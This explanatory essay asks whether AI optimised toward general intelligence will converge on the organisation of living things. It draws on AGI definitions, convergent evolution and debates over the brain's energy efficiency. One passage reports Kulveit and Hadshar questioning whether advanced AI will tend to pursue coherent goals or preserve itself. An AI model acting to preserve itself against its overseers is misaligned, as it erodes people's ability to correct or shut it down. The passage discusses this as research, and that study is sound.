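# Does optimising AI toward general intelligence converge on the organisation of living things?

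## The claim and its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a capable human. Nobody knows how such a system would have to work inside, but some writers think the best guess comes from biology. They argue that an AGI would need to run on little energy, act through a body, deal with other agents and keep adapting, that living things evolved under the same demands, and that very few designs can meet them all. They conclude that engineers who keep improving AI will end up with something that has the organisation of a living thing, even without trying to copy one. This is called convergence, where things with separate origins develop similar solutions because they face similar pressures. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar body shapes from very different ancestors.

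Others reply that engineers do not face an organism's constraints. They can buy more electricity, copy a finished system as often as they like, or scrap a design and start again, and no animal lineage can do any of that. Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the same words in different senses, starting with AGI.

### Artificial general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 for systems that would rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could take over any operation that otherwise needs human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the source of this history, is a Google DeepMind proposal to compare AI systems with a representative sample of adults on ten faculties, including learning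 and social cognition. It lists control of a body or robot as one item under the ability to generate outputs, and does not include energy use.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They give ten abilities equal weight. GPT-5 scored 57 per cent overall but zero on one of the ten, the storage of new long-term memories. Theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, counts as part of reasoning. They exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind, not its sensors and limbs.

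The two frameworks cover adaptability and social ability fairly well, embodiment barely, and energy efficiency not at all. The claim that every AGI must be energy-efficient and have a body therefore needs a further argument, perhaps from economics or physics.

Some definitions do include the missing demands. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, treats intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, so a system's intelligence depends partly on how much data and energy it needs to adapt. Bennett describes the outcome as *f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)), where *f*₁ is the software, *f*₂ is the hardware that turns software into behaviour, and *f*₃ is the environment that turns behaviour into success or failure. Bennett's reason for the definition is that the same program may fail on different hardware or in a different environment, so *f*₁ alone does not determine the outcome.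 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also favours adaptation, measured by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, and objects that definitions based on "cognitive tasks" exclude physical ones such as locomotion.

Under a definition like Bennett's, general intelligence requires energy efficiency almost by stipulation, which seems too easy a way to establish the claim. The plainer definition, human-level performance on most intellectual tasks, leaves open the more interesting question of whether an AGI must be efficient or embodied.

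### Three optimisers

"Optimising AI" can mean training, engineering or market selection. Training is the narrowest of these. A neural network contains thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a procedure called gradient descent changes them a little at a time to reduce the network's error (Erden 2025, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*). Gradient descent lowers whatever quantity the engineers have specified, so if that quantity doesn't include electricity use, training puts no direct pressure on the network to save electricity.

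Engineers do care about electricity, and they choose the network's architecture, its data and the chips it runs on. In the market, customers and investors then decide which systems get funded, copied and followed by new versions, and the outcome may be one nobody planned. *The convergent dynamic we missed* makes a similar distinction between internal optimisation toward explicit goals and external selection for needs that no one has stated.

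*Genes did misalignment first*, an essay by a writer with a doctorate in evolutionary biology, treats natural selection as analogous to gradient descent because both are optimisation processes. But an animal that runs out of energy dies and leaves no more offspring, whereas a network in training doesn't have to survive. The pressure to save energy that shaped organisms may therefore affect AI through the electricity bill and be absent from training. This pressure is strong for a robot with a small battery, but it could be quite weak for a model in a data centre whose owner earns far more from each answer than the power costs.

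### The principles at issue

An organisational principle is a way of arranging a system's parts and keeping them working together, whatever they are made of. Eight such principles recur in this debate. Most of the examples in the table come from *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026), which surveys how cells, tissues and animals solve problems. The figure for silent neurons comes from *Creating Intelligence* (Overmann, 2026), which presents a theory of how brains store and retrieve information.

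| Principle | What it means | A biological example |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of energy and wiring | Spending little on signals and connections | At any moment 99 per cent or more of the neurons in a brain are silent |
| Modularity | Groups of parts with dense connections inside and sparse ones between | An animal's circulatory, excretory and immune systems work together without a central controller |
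| Prediction | Anticipating input and responding mainly to the errors | Animals predict the sensations that their own movements cause, and so can tell them from outside events |
| Homeostasis | Keeping internal variables within the range a system needs to survive | People sweat when they are hot, which holds their temperature steady |
| Self-maintenance (autopoiesis) | Continually producing and repairing one's own parts | An axolotl regrows a lost limb |
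| Control spread over many scales | Parts solve local problems while larger wholes set the goals | A tail grafted onto a salamander's flank slowly turns into a limb |
| Cooperation that forms larger units | Separate individuals join into a new one | Cells form bodies; in cancer some of them go back to surviving and multiplying for themselves |
| Reproduction with selection | Copying with variation, where some variants leave more copies | Bacteria that survive an antibiotic pass their resistance on |

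Some of these principles are much harder to build into a machine than others. Chip designers already economise on wiring and divide their circuits into modules, and a thermostat has a crude form of homeostasis, but self-maintenance is harder to achieve. *Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) contrasts organisms, which harness energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, with present AI systems, which pursue only the goals that people assign to them. A machine could show the first three principles in the table without maintaining itself as an organism does.

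### Four levels of likeness

Two systems can resemble each other in their material, internal representations (how each encodes the things it deals with), organisation or behaviour. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed a similar scheme with three levels: what a system does, the process it uses, and its physical substrate. These match behaviour, representation and material fairly well. Organisation needs a separate category because two systems could run the same process while only one repairs itself.

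Image classifiers, networks that name what is in a picture, can agree with people in behaviour on ordinary photographs while representing the objects in them rather differently. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) uses these classifiers as its main case. A person and a classifier will both call a photograph of an apple an apple. But an attacker can compute a change to the pixels so faint that the person notices at most a little noise and still sees an apple, while the classifier labels the picture a toaster with high confidence.

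In the experiment the essay describes, Fort and colleagues then trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. To fool these networks, an attack had to change the image in ways that people could recognise. To get an elephant classified as a dinosaur, for instance, the attack coloured the elephant green and gave it spikes. The networks' representations had moved closer to human ones, but the networks were still software on ordinary chips and no nearer to maintaining themselves.

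Burnell and colleagues deliberately measure what a system accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. A perfect score on all ten of their faculties would therefore show likeness in behaviour but leave open whether the system shared any of an organism's organisation.

### The argument as premises

Call energy efficiency, embodiment, social ability and adaptability the four demands. The case for convergence then runs as follows.

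1. General intelligence requires the four demands.
2. Living things evolved to meet the same demands under the same physics.
3. Few designs meet all of them.
4. So AI under optimisation for general intelligence will approach the design of living things.

The opening premise depends on what AGI means. A defender can limit the claim to a conditional one, that if engineers build an AGI that meets the four demands, it will resemble life. This version is easier to defend but applies to fewer systems. It might apply to a household robot that has to learn a new kitchen, but not to a system that proves theorems in a data centre.

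Premise 2 is secure about the physics, which is certainly the same, but less secure about the demands. Pezzulo and Levin write that living things must sustain themselves on limited resources, deal with a changing environment, and cooperate and compete with others, which is close to the four demands. But they add that AI systems, which people largely design, are under different pressures.

The claim depends mainly on the premise that few designs can meet all the demands. Jonas Moman, in *The Convergence Paradox*, offers a general reason to believe this premise. Each new demand either shrinks the set of workable designs or leaves it the same size. This is correct, but it doesn't show how many designs remain after four demands, or how varied they are. Pezzulo and Levin suggest that natural and artificial systems may share a "relatively narrow landscape of viable solutions", but they label the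 suggestion speculative.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion needs one more step. Suppose only five quite different designs meet the four demands, and living things have one of them. Engineers who start from today's networks and chips might reach one of the other four and stop there. A defender therefore has to show either that these designs are all much alike or that optimisation leads to the one living things have from almost any starting point.

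### Weak, middle and strong claims

People who say that AI is becoming lifelike may mean one of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weak claim is that capable AI shares some features with organisms. Hardly anyone would deny this, but it does little to support convergence, because engineers took some of those features from biology. Overmann traces today's networks back to Frank Rosenblatt, who suggested in 1958 that information is stored in adjustable connection strengths, an idea meant to mimic synapses. Features copied in this way are inherited, so they give no evidence that similar pressures produce similar designs.

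The middle claim is that each of the four demands pushes separate designs toward the same features that living things have. Researchers can test this one demand at a time. For example, they can penalise connections in a simulated network and see whether modules appear that nobody designed.

The strong claim is that a system that meets all four demands will have the organisation of a living thing, including self-maintenance. The middle claim could be true even if this one is false. We can easily imagine a machine that saves energy, predicts its surroundings, works well with others and learns throughout its life, but relies on technicians for every spare part.

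### Predicting convergence and advising imitation

Much of the writing that seems to support convergence is really advice on how to design AI. Overmann grants that a future synthetic intelligence "may diverge from biology" but still recommends biological plausibility as an engineering strategy for saving energy and learning continuously. Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles from living things and hope engineers will use them. Erden wants AI design to learn from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in development produce new forms. Bennett recommends delegating control to lower levels of a system, as bodies do.

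Advising engineers to copy the design of living things is different from forecasting that optimisation will lead to it, and in one way the advice counts against the forecast. If optimisation led to that design unaided, nobody would need to urge engineers towards it. An adviser could answer that copying only gets AI sooner to where it is going anyway. That may be right, but once engineers have copied the design, any likeness that follows comes from the copying and is not evidence of convergence.

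Actual predictions are rarer. Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, makes the plainest one, that economically efficient AGI will have to be brain-like if brains already run close to the physical limits of efficiency. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect that if AI follows the path of earlier evolutionary transitions, it will advance through societies of agents rather than as a single mind. Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, more tentatively propose convergent evolution as a guide to the pressures that advanced AI will face. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, treats AI as part of the history of life on Earth. This is a different thesis, because AI that continued life would resemble it by descent rather than by convergence.

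On the sceptical side, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* accepts that learning systems often converge on the same concepts but says this agreement can fail when the architecture or the training pressure changes. Burnell and colleagues think that parts of human cognition are likely to be irrelevant to AI, and that AI is likely to develop cognitive processes that people lack.

Whether a lifelike AI would be conscious is a separate question. All eight principles describe arrangements that an outside observer could check for, so someone could accept the strong claim and still deny that the resulting machine feels anything. A philosopher who ties consciousness to self-maintenance would disagree, but only by adding a premise about consciousness to the argument for convergence.

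## What convergent evolution can and cannot show

Sharks and dolphins both evolved streamlined bodies, although sharks descend from small spiny fish and dolphins from a four-legged land mammal. Ichthyosaurs, marine reptiles that died out about 90 million years ago, also evolved this shape. All three groups chased prey at speed and so faced the same hydrodynamic constraints.

Kulveit and Hadshar's post, *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, uses sharks and dolphins to explain a few terms from evolutionary biology. The selection pressure is the need to move through water fast without wasting energy. The attractor is the body shape that meets this need. The basin is the region of designs within which selection pulls a lineage toward that shape, just as rain that falls inside a river basin, but not beyond its ridge, ends up in the same river.

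Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who have 3D models of Earth's animals and some of their history, but know nothing about the physics of our universe. The aliens could probably work out a good deal about water from the shapes that keep recurring. Kulveit and Hadshar think we are in a similar position with intelligence. We don't know its laws, but we can look at which solutions evolution reached repeatedly and guess at the pressures behind them.

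### Getting into the basin

The shape dolphins share with sharks depends on having a backbone. Squid and lobsters, which have none, hunt in the same sea but look nothing like either. Backbones evolved only once, so a shape that seems inevitable among vertebrates depends on an event that might never have happened. Similarly, trees evolved many times, but only among plants with internal vessels for carrying water, and those vessels seem to have evolved once.

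Kulveit and Hadshar conclude that every case of convergence depends on something further back, either an accident of history or a particular starting point. A trait that is convergent among animals could therefore be nearly certain for any animal with a backbone, or for anything with neurons, and still give us no information about a neural network on a chip.

A trait can also be common without convergence. Horses and zebras both have hooves because their common ancestor had them, so the two species supply one piece of evidence about hooves rather than two. Kulveit and Hadshar use hoofed animals in general as their example of inheritance, which biologists call homology. That example is messier, since claws probably turned into hooves more than once, but it's still right not to count inherited similarities as convergence. Showing that selection leads to a trait requires counting its separate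 origins, because the number of species with the trait shows only that it does no great harm.

With AI, the equivalent mistake would be to treat every model that shares a feature as independent evidence of convergence. Nearly all language models use variants of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, and they learn from much of the same human text, so for many purposes a hundred models are closer to one independent origin than to a hundred.

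### Four candidates

Kulveit and Hadshar suggest four traits whose repeated evolution might reveal pressures that also apply to advanced AI.

Multicellularity evolved independently at least 11 times. One proposed explanation is a pressure to "specialise and trade", in which some cells get better at moving and others at processing food, and together they outdo cells that each do everything. Human economies divide labour for a similar reason. This pressure should be weaker where a single individual is easy to scale up, or where individuals find it hard to coordinate. Engineers can make one AI model much larger, which reduces the need for a collective, but copies of a model can also exchange messages easily, which makes a collective easier to run. The same proposal holds that groups of language models might form larger systems as cells did, but its account of the basin doesn't settle whether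 they will.

Agency, in their sense, means that an observer can predict what a system does by assuming it has goals. Many animals are agents, but mostly weak ones, because predicting them also requires knowing a lot about their instincts and habits. The authors tentatively guess that pursuing a goal coherently takes extra information processing, which often isn't worth it. If they are right, animals may be a poor guide to AI, because an AI with abundant computation could become a far more coherent agent than any animal.

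Some form of higher intelligence evolved in primates, crows and their relatives, whales and dolphins, and elephants. Biologists have not agreed on why, but one hypothesis is that social life drove it. An animal in an unchanging environment soon gains little from a bigger brain. But if the hardest part of its environment is other clever animals, each improvement in one makes life harder for the rest, which can drive them to become cleverer too. The fourth candidate is sentience, which the authors call highly speculative and include mainly because it matters morally.

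In the comments on the post, Kulveit added 20 more candidates that GPT-4 had generated, including modularity, homeostasis and energy efficiency. GPT-4 matched most of them with an example from business or technology, but it didn't say how often any of them had arisen independently or what they were contingent on. Lists like this are easy to write and show very little about convergence.

Biology is very different from AI, which is an obvious objection to using it as evidence. Kulveit and Hadshar agree that the two differ, but reply that evolution explored control algorithms and ways of processing information as well as body shapes. A good solution to a control problem might carry over to silicon, unlike a fin. This seems the best reason to take biological evidence seriously, but evolution could only select among algorithms that biological circuits can run. Neurons are slow, and a design that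 works best with slow parts may not be the best one for a chip.

Kulveit and Hadshar also use convergence to question the common assumption in AI alignment that any sufficiently intelligent system will develop coherent goals or try to preserve itself. They think it plausible that some of these convergent tendencies do not extend to advanced AI, or that the pressures behind them are too weak to dominate. They want people who make such claims to say which conditions the convergence depends on and whether AI will meet them.

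### Replaying the tape

An older dispute over the repeatability of evolution underlies all this. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould discussed the Burgess Shale, a Canadian fossil bed full of strange Cambrian animals, most of which left no descendants. He imagined rewinding the tape of life to the Cambrian period and letting it run again to "see if the repetition looks at all like the original" (quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*). Gould thought it would not. In his view, the surviving lineages were lucky rather than better designed, and a million replays would probably never produce anything like *Homo sapiens* again.

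Simon Conway Morris studied the same fossils and drew the opposite conclusion. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* (Tobler, Greenway and Kelley, 2026) describes his view that evolution follows a predictable path, like a drop of water that gravity pulls to the ocean, because the problems life faces have a finite number of engineering solutions. The premise that few designs can meet the four demands applies a version of this view to machines.

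Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale. Richard Lenski's laboratory began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor in 1988. All twelve evolved to grow faster in their flasks, as Conway Morris might have predicted. But after about 31,000 generations only one had evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, although every flask had contained citrate from the start. When Zachary Blount restarted this population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only in bacteria from its later generations. The ability evidently depended on earlier mutations that the ancestor lacked.

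Wild populations show a similar mixture. Sticklebacks have repeatedly lost their armour plates after moving into streams with few predators, and *Towards a unified framework to study causality in Earth–life systems* reports that the losses came from mutations in the same genes. Orgogozo's wider survey of animals, plants and yeasts, *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (2015), found many such cases and argued that evolution can be fairly predictable at higher levels even though individual mutations are not.

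Tobler and colleagues studied when convergence is strong and when it is weak. They compared ten lineages of fish that had independently colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that poisons most animals. For each of the 45 pairs of lineages, they counted how many of 11,390 genes had shifted their activity in the gills of both. The count ranged from 0 to 412. Pairs from springs with similar water and climate converged more, but closely related pairs did not converge more than distantly related ones. The description "toxic spring" was too coarse to predict how much two lineages would converge, and "needs to save energy" may be just as coarse for predicting how AI will be organised.

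Three of these species live in the same spring and show strong convergence in gene activity, but hardly any in the underlying DNA. Tobler and colleagues think this partly reconciles the two positions, because Gould is closer to the truth about genomes and Conway Morris about the traits they produce. But all the fish started with the same ancient mechanism for breaking down small amounts of hydrogen sulfide, and only had to adjust it. Convergence is much easier between relatives that start with the same parts than between a fish and a machine.

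### Birds, mammals and octopuses

Nervous systems offer a harder test, because some very distantly related animals behave intelligently. Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago. Both process sensory information in the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which in mammals includes the neocortex. In both, some neurons receive signals from a relay called the thalamus, a second group integrates them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about whether the common ancestor already had this circuit.

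Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, tried to determine whether birds and mammals inherited their sensory circuits from a common ancestor or evolved them separately. They used a chemical that labels newly formed cells to find out when the neurons in each part of the circuits appear in chicks, geckos and mice. In one of the chick's circuits, the neurons that receive input form first, whereas in mice other neurons form before them. The chick's circuit also grows from a different region of the embryonic brain. The same method had earlier shown that the circuits of the cerebellum develop in the same order across species, as expected of an inherited structure. The team concluded that the sensory circuits of birds and mammals evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced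 brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compared them to the wings of birds and bats.

The comparison with wings also holds in another way. Birds and bats both evolved wings from an inherited forelimb, and the brain circuits also contain inherited parts. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues found that the inhibitory neurons, which damp the activity of other neurons, are much alike in chicks and mice, while most of the excitatory ones have diverged. Two other studies of the chicken brain published the same month, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* and *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, also found that the inhibitory cells are similar across species. Both reported that one group of excitatory neurons in birds resembles those in the deep layers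 of the mammalian cortex.

Researchers still disagree about how independent the two origins were. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that inherited neurons must develop in corresponding places and a corresponding order. Researchers who judge by gene activity instead tend to conclude that more was inherited, and *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* (2026) describes the cell types of vertebrate forebrains as deeply conserved despite very different layouts.

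Bird and mammal brains are laid out differently. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, report that birds have cortex-like layers only in the sensory areas of the pallium. In the region that functions like the mammalian prefrontal cortex, neurons form clusters instead. Layers may suit the senses because they let several circuits analyse each point of an image, an advantage that matters less for making decisions. Both the bird region and the prefrontal cortex are network hubs, with strong connections to many specialised areas. If anything about these brains is necessary for intelligence, a network with hubs seems a better candidate than a layered cortex. But Maldarelli and Güntürkün leave open whether such hubs come from common descent or from convergence.

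Octopuses are much more distant relatives. An octopus has around 500 million neurons, about 500 times as many as a bee, according to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025). Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, note that most of these neurons are in the arms, and that a severed arm keeps exploring. The central brain lacks the body map found in the motor areas of mammals. Octopuses are also mostly solitary and short-lived, and brain size among cephalopods is not correlated with how social they are, so the social race that Kulveit and Hadshar describe cannot be the only route to a large brain. The cephalopod route may have begun with a chance change in anatomy. *Giant genome of the vampire squid* (2025) mentions the possibility that losing the protective shell drove the evolution of their complex nervous systems.

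Barton and Barrett argue that similar pressures have not, to any great extent, produced similar intelligence in octopuses and vertebrates. Both groups solve problems, but similar behaviour need not come from similar processes. They also object that scientists ask whether crows are "feathered apes" but never whether apes are wingless crows, because the list of abilities to look for comes from human psychology. If researchers define intelligence loosely enough, it will be convergent almost automatically, and its convergence will then be weak evidence about how an intelligent system must work inside.

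Even octopuses are not a fully independent case. Their eyes and ours are a textbook example of convergence, but *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system* (2025) suggests that two types of light-sensing cell and two populations of neurons may already have existed in the eye of the common ancestor. More basically, mammals, birds and octopuses all inherited neurons. Complex intelligence evolved perhaps three times among them, but always from these shared parts, so they can't show whether intelligence made from other parts would have the same organisation.

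### Wings and wheels

Engineering and evolution can converge on similar designs even with entirely different parts. Albatrosses and gliders both have long, narrow wings, because such wings lose less energy to the swirling air at their tips. But aeroplanes don't flap. A bird has to get both lift and thrust from its wings, since its muscles can only pull back and forth and it has no propeller. Around 1800 George Cayley proposed using a fixed wing for lift and a separate device for thrust, and practical aeroplanes followed that plan.

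Both sides of the debate can cite the aeroplane, because it has wings like a bird's but doesn't flap them. Any wing has to suit the physics of air, but birds flap because of the limits of muscle, which don't apply to an engine. Some of the likeness is also copied, since the Wright brothers got the idea of steering by twisting the wings from watching birds.

Wheels are the reverse case. Engineers use them constantly, but animals never evolved them as part of a limb. Many bacteria do swim by spinning a filament with a molecular motor, but in a larger body, blood vessels and nerves would have to cross a freely turning joint and would twist until they broke. A half-evolved wheel would also be useless, and even a finished one works badly without hard, flat ground.

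A car's wheel avoids the first problem because it doesn't need blood. It never grows or heals, and when it wears out a mechanic replaces it. Cars can have wheels partly because they do not maintain themselves. This counts against the strong claim, which includes self-maintenance. A machine that others repair can use designs that no organism could, and some of those designs may be better.

### A test for convergence

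These cases suggest that any feature AI shares with living things supports the claim of convergence if it meets three conditions.

1. Independent lineages reached it, so that it is not one invention counted many times.
2. Its cause is a pressure that AI also faces, such as the physics of air for a wing, and not a limit peculiar to bodies, such as the back-and-forth action of muscle.
3. AI did not inherit it from us, either through engineers who copied biology or through human data.

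The long narrow wing easily meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third to the extent that designers found it by calculation or in wind tunnels. Flapping fails the second. The hubs in bird and mammal brains might meet the second, since any large network has to move information between its specialised parts, but it is uncertain whether they evolved independently. Self-maintenance does poorly on the first condition, because all known life descends from a common ancestor that already maintained itself.

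A feature that fails may still appear in AI, but its presence in organisms is then no reason to expect it. AI is easier to study than life in one respect, because researchers can train the same network from many random starting points and see how often a feature recurs. This makes Gould's replay of evolution a practical experiment for small neural networks.

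## The argument from the energy efficiency of the brain

Of the four demands, energy efficiency has the most detailed argument for convergence. A human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts, about as much as an LED bulb, while a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI, draws several hundred watts. Jacob Cannell's argument in *Brain Efficiency* has three steps.

1. The brain is about as efficient as any conventional computer of its size and speed could be.
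2. Economic pressure pushes AI towards the same physical limits.
3. Designs that work near those limits are brain-like, so AGI will be brain-like too.

Cannell expects AI to be "brain-like" in three ways: chips that resemble nervous tissue, circuits that resemble the brain's, and training that resembles a human upbringing. The energy calculations mainly concern the chips. A chip laid out like nervous tissue could still run a network that had learned very differently from a human.

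### The price of a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit. The bit could be 0 or 1 before the erasure, but it is always 0 afterwards. The laws of physics don't allow information to be destroyed, so the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The smallest possible amount of heat, the Landauer limit, is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or 0.018 electronvolts (an electronvolt is the energy one electron gains from one volt).

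An ordinary switch can't run on that little energy, because heat can flip it. If an energy barrier of height *E* holds the switch in place, heat flips it with a probability of roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). A barrier of *kT* ln 2 makes that probability one half, so the switch stores nothing. A barrier of 0.1 electronvolts lowers it to about 2 per cent, and a barrier of one electronvolt to about 2 in 10¹⁷. A GPU has tens of billions of switches that can each flip a billion times a second, so they need barriers of at least one electronvolt. Neurons work at around 0.07 volts and can use unreliable parts, because each signal averages over a great many ions.

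DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, objected that a high energy barrier need not mean a high energy loss. In principle, a computer can recover most of the energy that held the bit in place and lose only *kT* ln 2. Cannell replied that conventional computers, like brains, lose all of that energy at every switch. Cannell described reversible computing, which aims to recover the energy, as a field with roughly one researcher and some graduate students.

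### Long wires and slow clocks

Brains and chips use energy to send signals along wires as well as for switching. Both are mostly wiring by volume, and Cannell estimates that a reliable signal in a very fine wire loses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre. A GPU's main memory sits about three centimetres from the circuits that do the arithmetic. A network the size of a brain would need about 10¹⁵ bits to store the strengths of its connections. Reading them all once over that distance would take about 3,000 joules, and doing so a hundred times a second would take 300 kilowatts.

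A brain avoids this energy use because each synapse both stores a connection strength and applies it. Only the outputs of neurons have to travel far, and a brain has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. Neuromorphic chips copy this arrangement by keeping memory and computation together.

Cannell also uses energy to explain why brains are so slow. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, a million times slower than a computer's clock. An energy budget limits how many bits a machine can move each second, so it can either read a small memory very often, as a GPU does, or read a huge one rarely, as a brain does. An artificial brain the size of a melon that used 10 watts at the brain's own speed would use about 10 kilowatts at a thousand times that speed and 10 megawatts at a million times, and it would have to shed all of that power as heat.

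A large, slow memory may well be the better choice for a machine that learns, because the machine has to keep what it has learned. Cannell estimates that a lifetime of human experience, well compressed, comes to about 10¹⁵ bits. The brain has around 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses that store about 5 bits each, which is also about 10¹⁵ bits. Cannell doubts that this is a coincidence, although both estimates are rough enough that it could be one.

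### The brain's energy budget

Suppose each of those synapses handles one signal every two seconds on average. The brain then performs 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second, and at 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules. That is over 30 million times the Landauer limit for one bit. Whether the brain is efficient therefore depends on how much computation each synaptic operation performs.

Cannell treats each operation as an analogue multiplication with a precision of up to 8 bits, or one part in 256. An analogue device represents a number by how many charged particles move, and this count fluctuates randomly. With *N* particles the relative error is about 1/√*N*, so *b* bits of precision take about 2²ᵇ particles. Eight bits take 65,536 particles, or roughly 10⁵. At 0.1 electronvolts each, these particles need 10⁴ electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. The minimum power for 10¹⁴ operations a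 second is therefore 0.16 watts, and the brain uses about 60 times that.

Including the energy needed for wiring narrows the gap. Cannell's figures imply that a brain has about 10⁹ metres of nerve fibre. If the fibre carries 10 bits a second and each bit takes 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre, the wiring needs about one watt. Less reliable signals could reduce this to a tenth of a watt. The table gives the result under several assumptions, for a brain that uses 10 watts.

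| Assumption | Least power needed | How far the brain exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ eight-bit analogue operations a second | 0.16 watts | 60 times |
| The same, plus reliable wiring | 1.2 watts | 9 times |
| 10¹⁵ eight-bit analogue operations a second, without wiring | 1.6 watts | 6 times |
| 10¹⁴ five-bit analogue operations a second, without wiring | 0.0025 watts | 4,000 times |
| 10¹⁴ eight-bit digital operations a second at the Landauer limit, without wiring | 0.000005 watts | 2 million times |

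The five-bit row matters because Cannell himself cites measurements of about five bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. *Brain Efficiency* replies that synapses vary, and that the few precise ones dominate the average because energy use rises steeply with precision. This is true if enough synapses reach eight bits, but the result is then sensitive to how many do, which nobody has measured well.

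The digital row follows from DaemonicSigil's point that physics does not require multiplication to be done with an analogue device. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers need not use more than about 0.32 electronvolts. Cannell called this nonsense as a guide to real machines, since a working multiplier contains many switches with wires between them. Cannell estimated that digital and analogue multipliers use about the same energy at around eight bits.

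A well-known disagreement about the brain's efficiency depends largely on which row one picks. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, claimed that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because neurons must pump thousands of ions back across their membranes after every signal. Cannell disputed this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), but he was asking how little energy a machine could use to do what synapses and nerve fibres do in roughly the way they do it, while Yudkowsky was asking how little energy physics requires for the same computation by any method. Their answers can differ by a factor of a million without either being wrong about the physics.

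The wiring estimate turned out to be the weakest part of the calculation. Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a full hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, explains why real chips still lose so much. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Engineers use the higher voltage for both because it is far simpler. The energy lost rises with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose up to a million times more than necessary. Byrnes lists several devices that could fix the mismatch, such as microscopic voltage converters, but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon.

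Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a prize for checking Cannell's calculations, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reports the outcome. One entrant, spxtr, calculated that an ordinary coaxial cable loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per bit per millimetre, far below the minimum of about 10 that Cannell had claimed. Cannell replied that such cables are far too thick to use inside a chip. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, became much more sceptical of its physics but still thought its points about design trade-offs were important.

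Cannell eventually agreed to say that the brain is near the limits for "conventional computation", which is much easier to defend. This narrower claim weakens the argument for convergence, because a limit on conventional computers, unlike a thermodynamic limit, doesn't apply to every possible machine. Optical links or reversible circuits would also be efficient without being at all like nervous tissue.

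### Efficient at what?

Even if every synapse were perfectly efficient, the brain could still waste energy on a particular task. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person a couple of minutes, so a 10-watt brain uses over 1,000 joules on it, while a chip uses a few trillionths of a joule. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at such arithmetic, and limits the claim to tasks that mattered in evolution, such as vision.

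Yudkowsky argues more broadly that slow parts rule out whole families of algorithms. One fast processor can do the work of a thousand slow ones by taking their steps in turn, but a thousand slow processors can't generally speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Neurons are so slow that the brain has to recognise a face in about a hundred successive steps. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* imagined a way of processing images that evolution could never have found, because it needed far fewer operations in total but a thousand of them in sequence.

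Cannell takes the small number of steps as evidence that the brain's circuits are close to optimal, and infers that no machine with the same clock speed could think much faster. That seems right, but energy use depends mostly on the number of operations, which can be large even when the number of steps is small. A computer that can take more steps might need much less energy overall.

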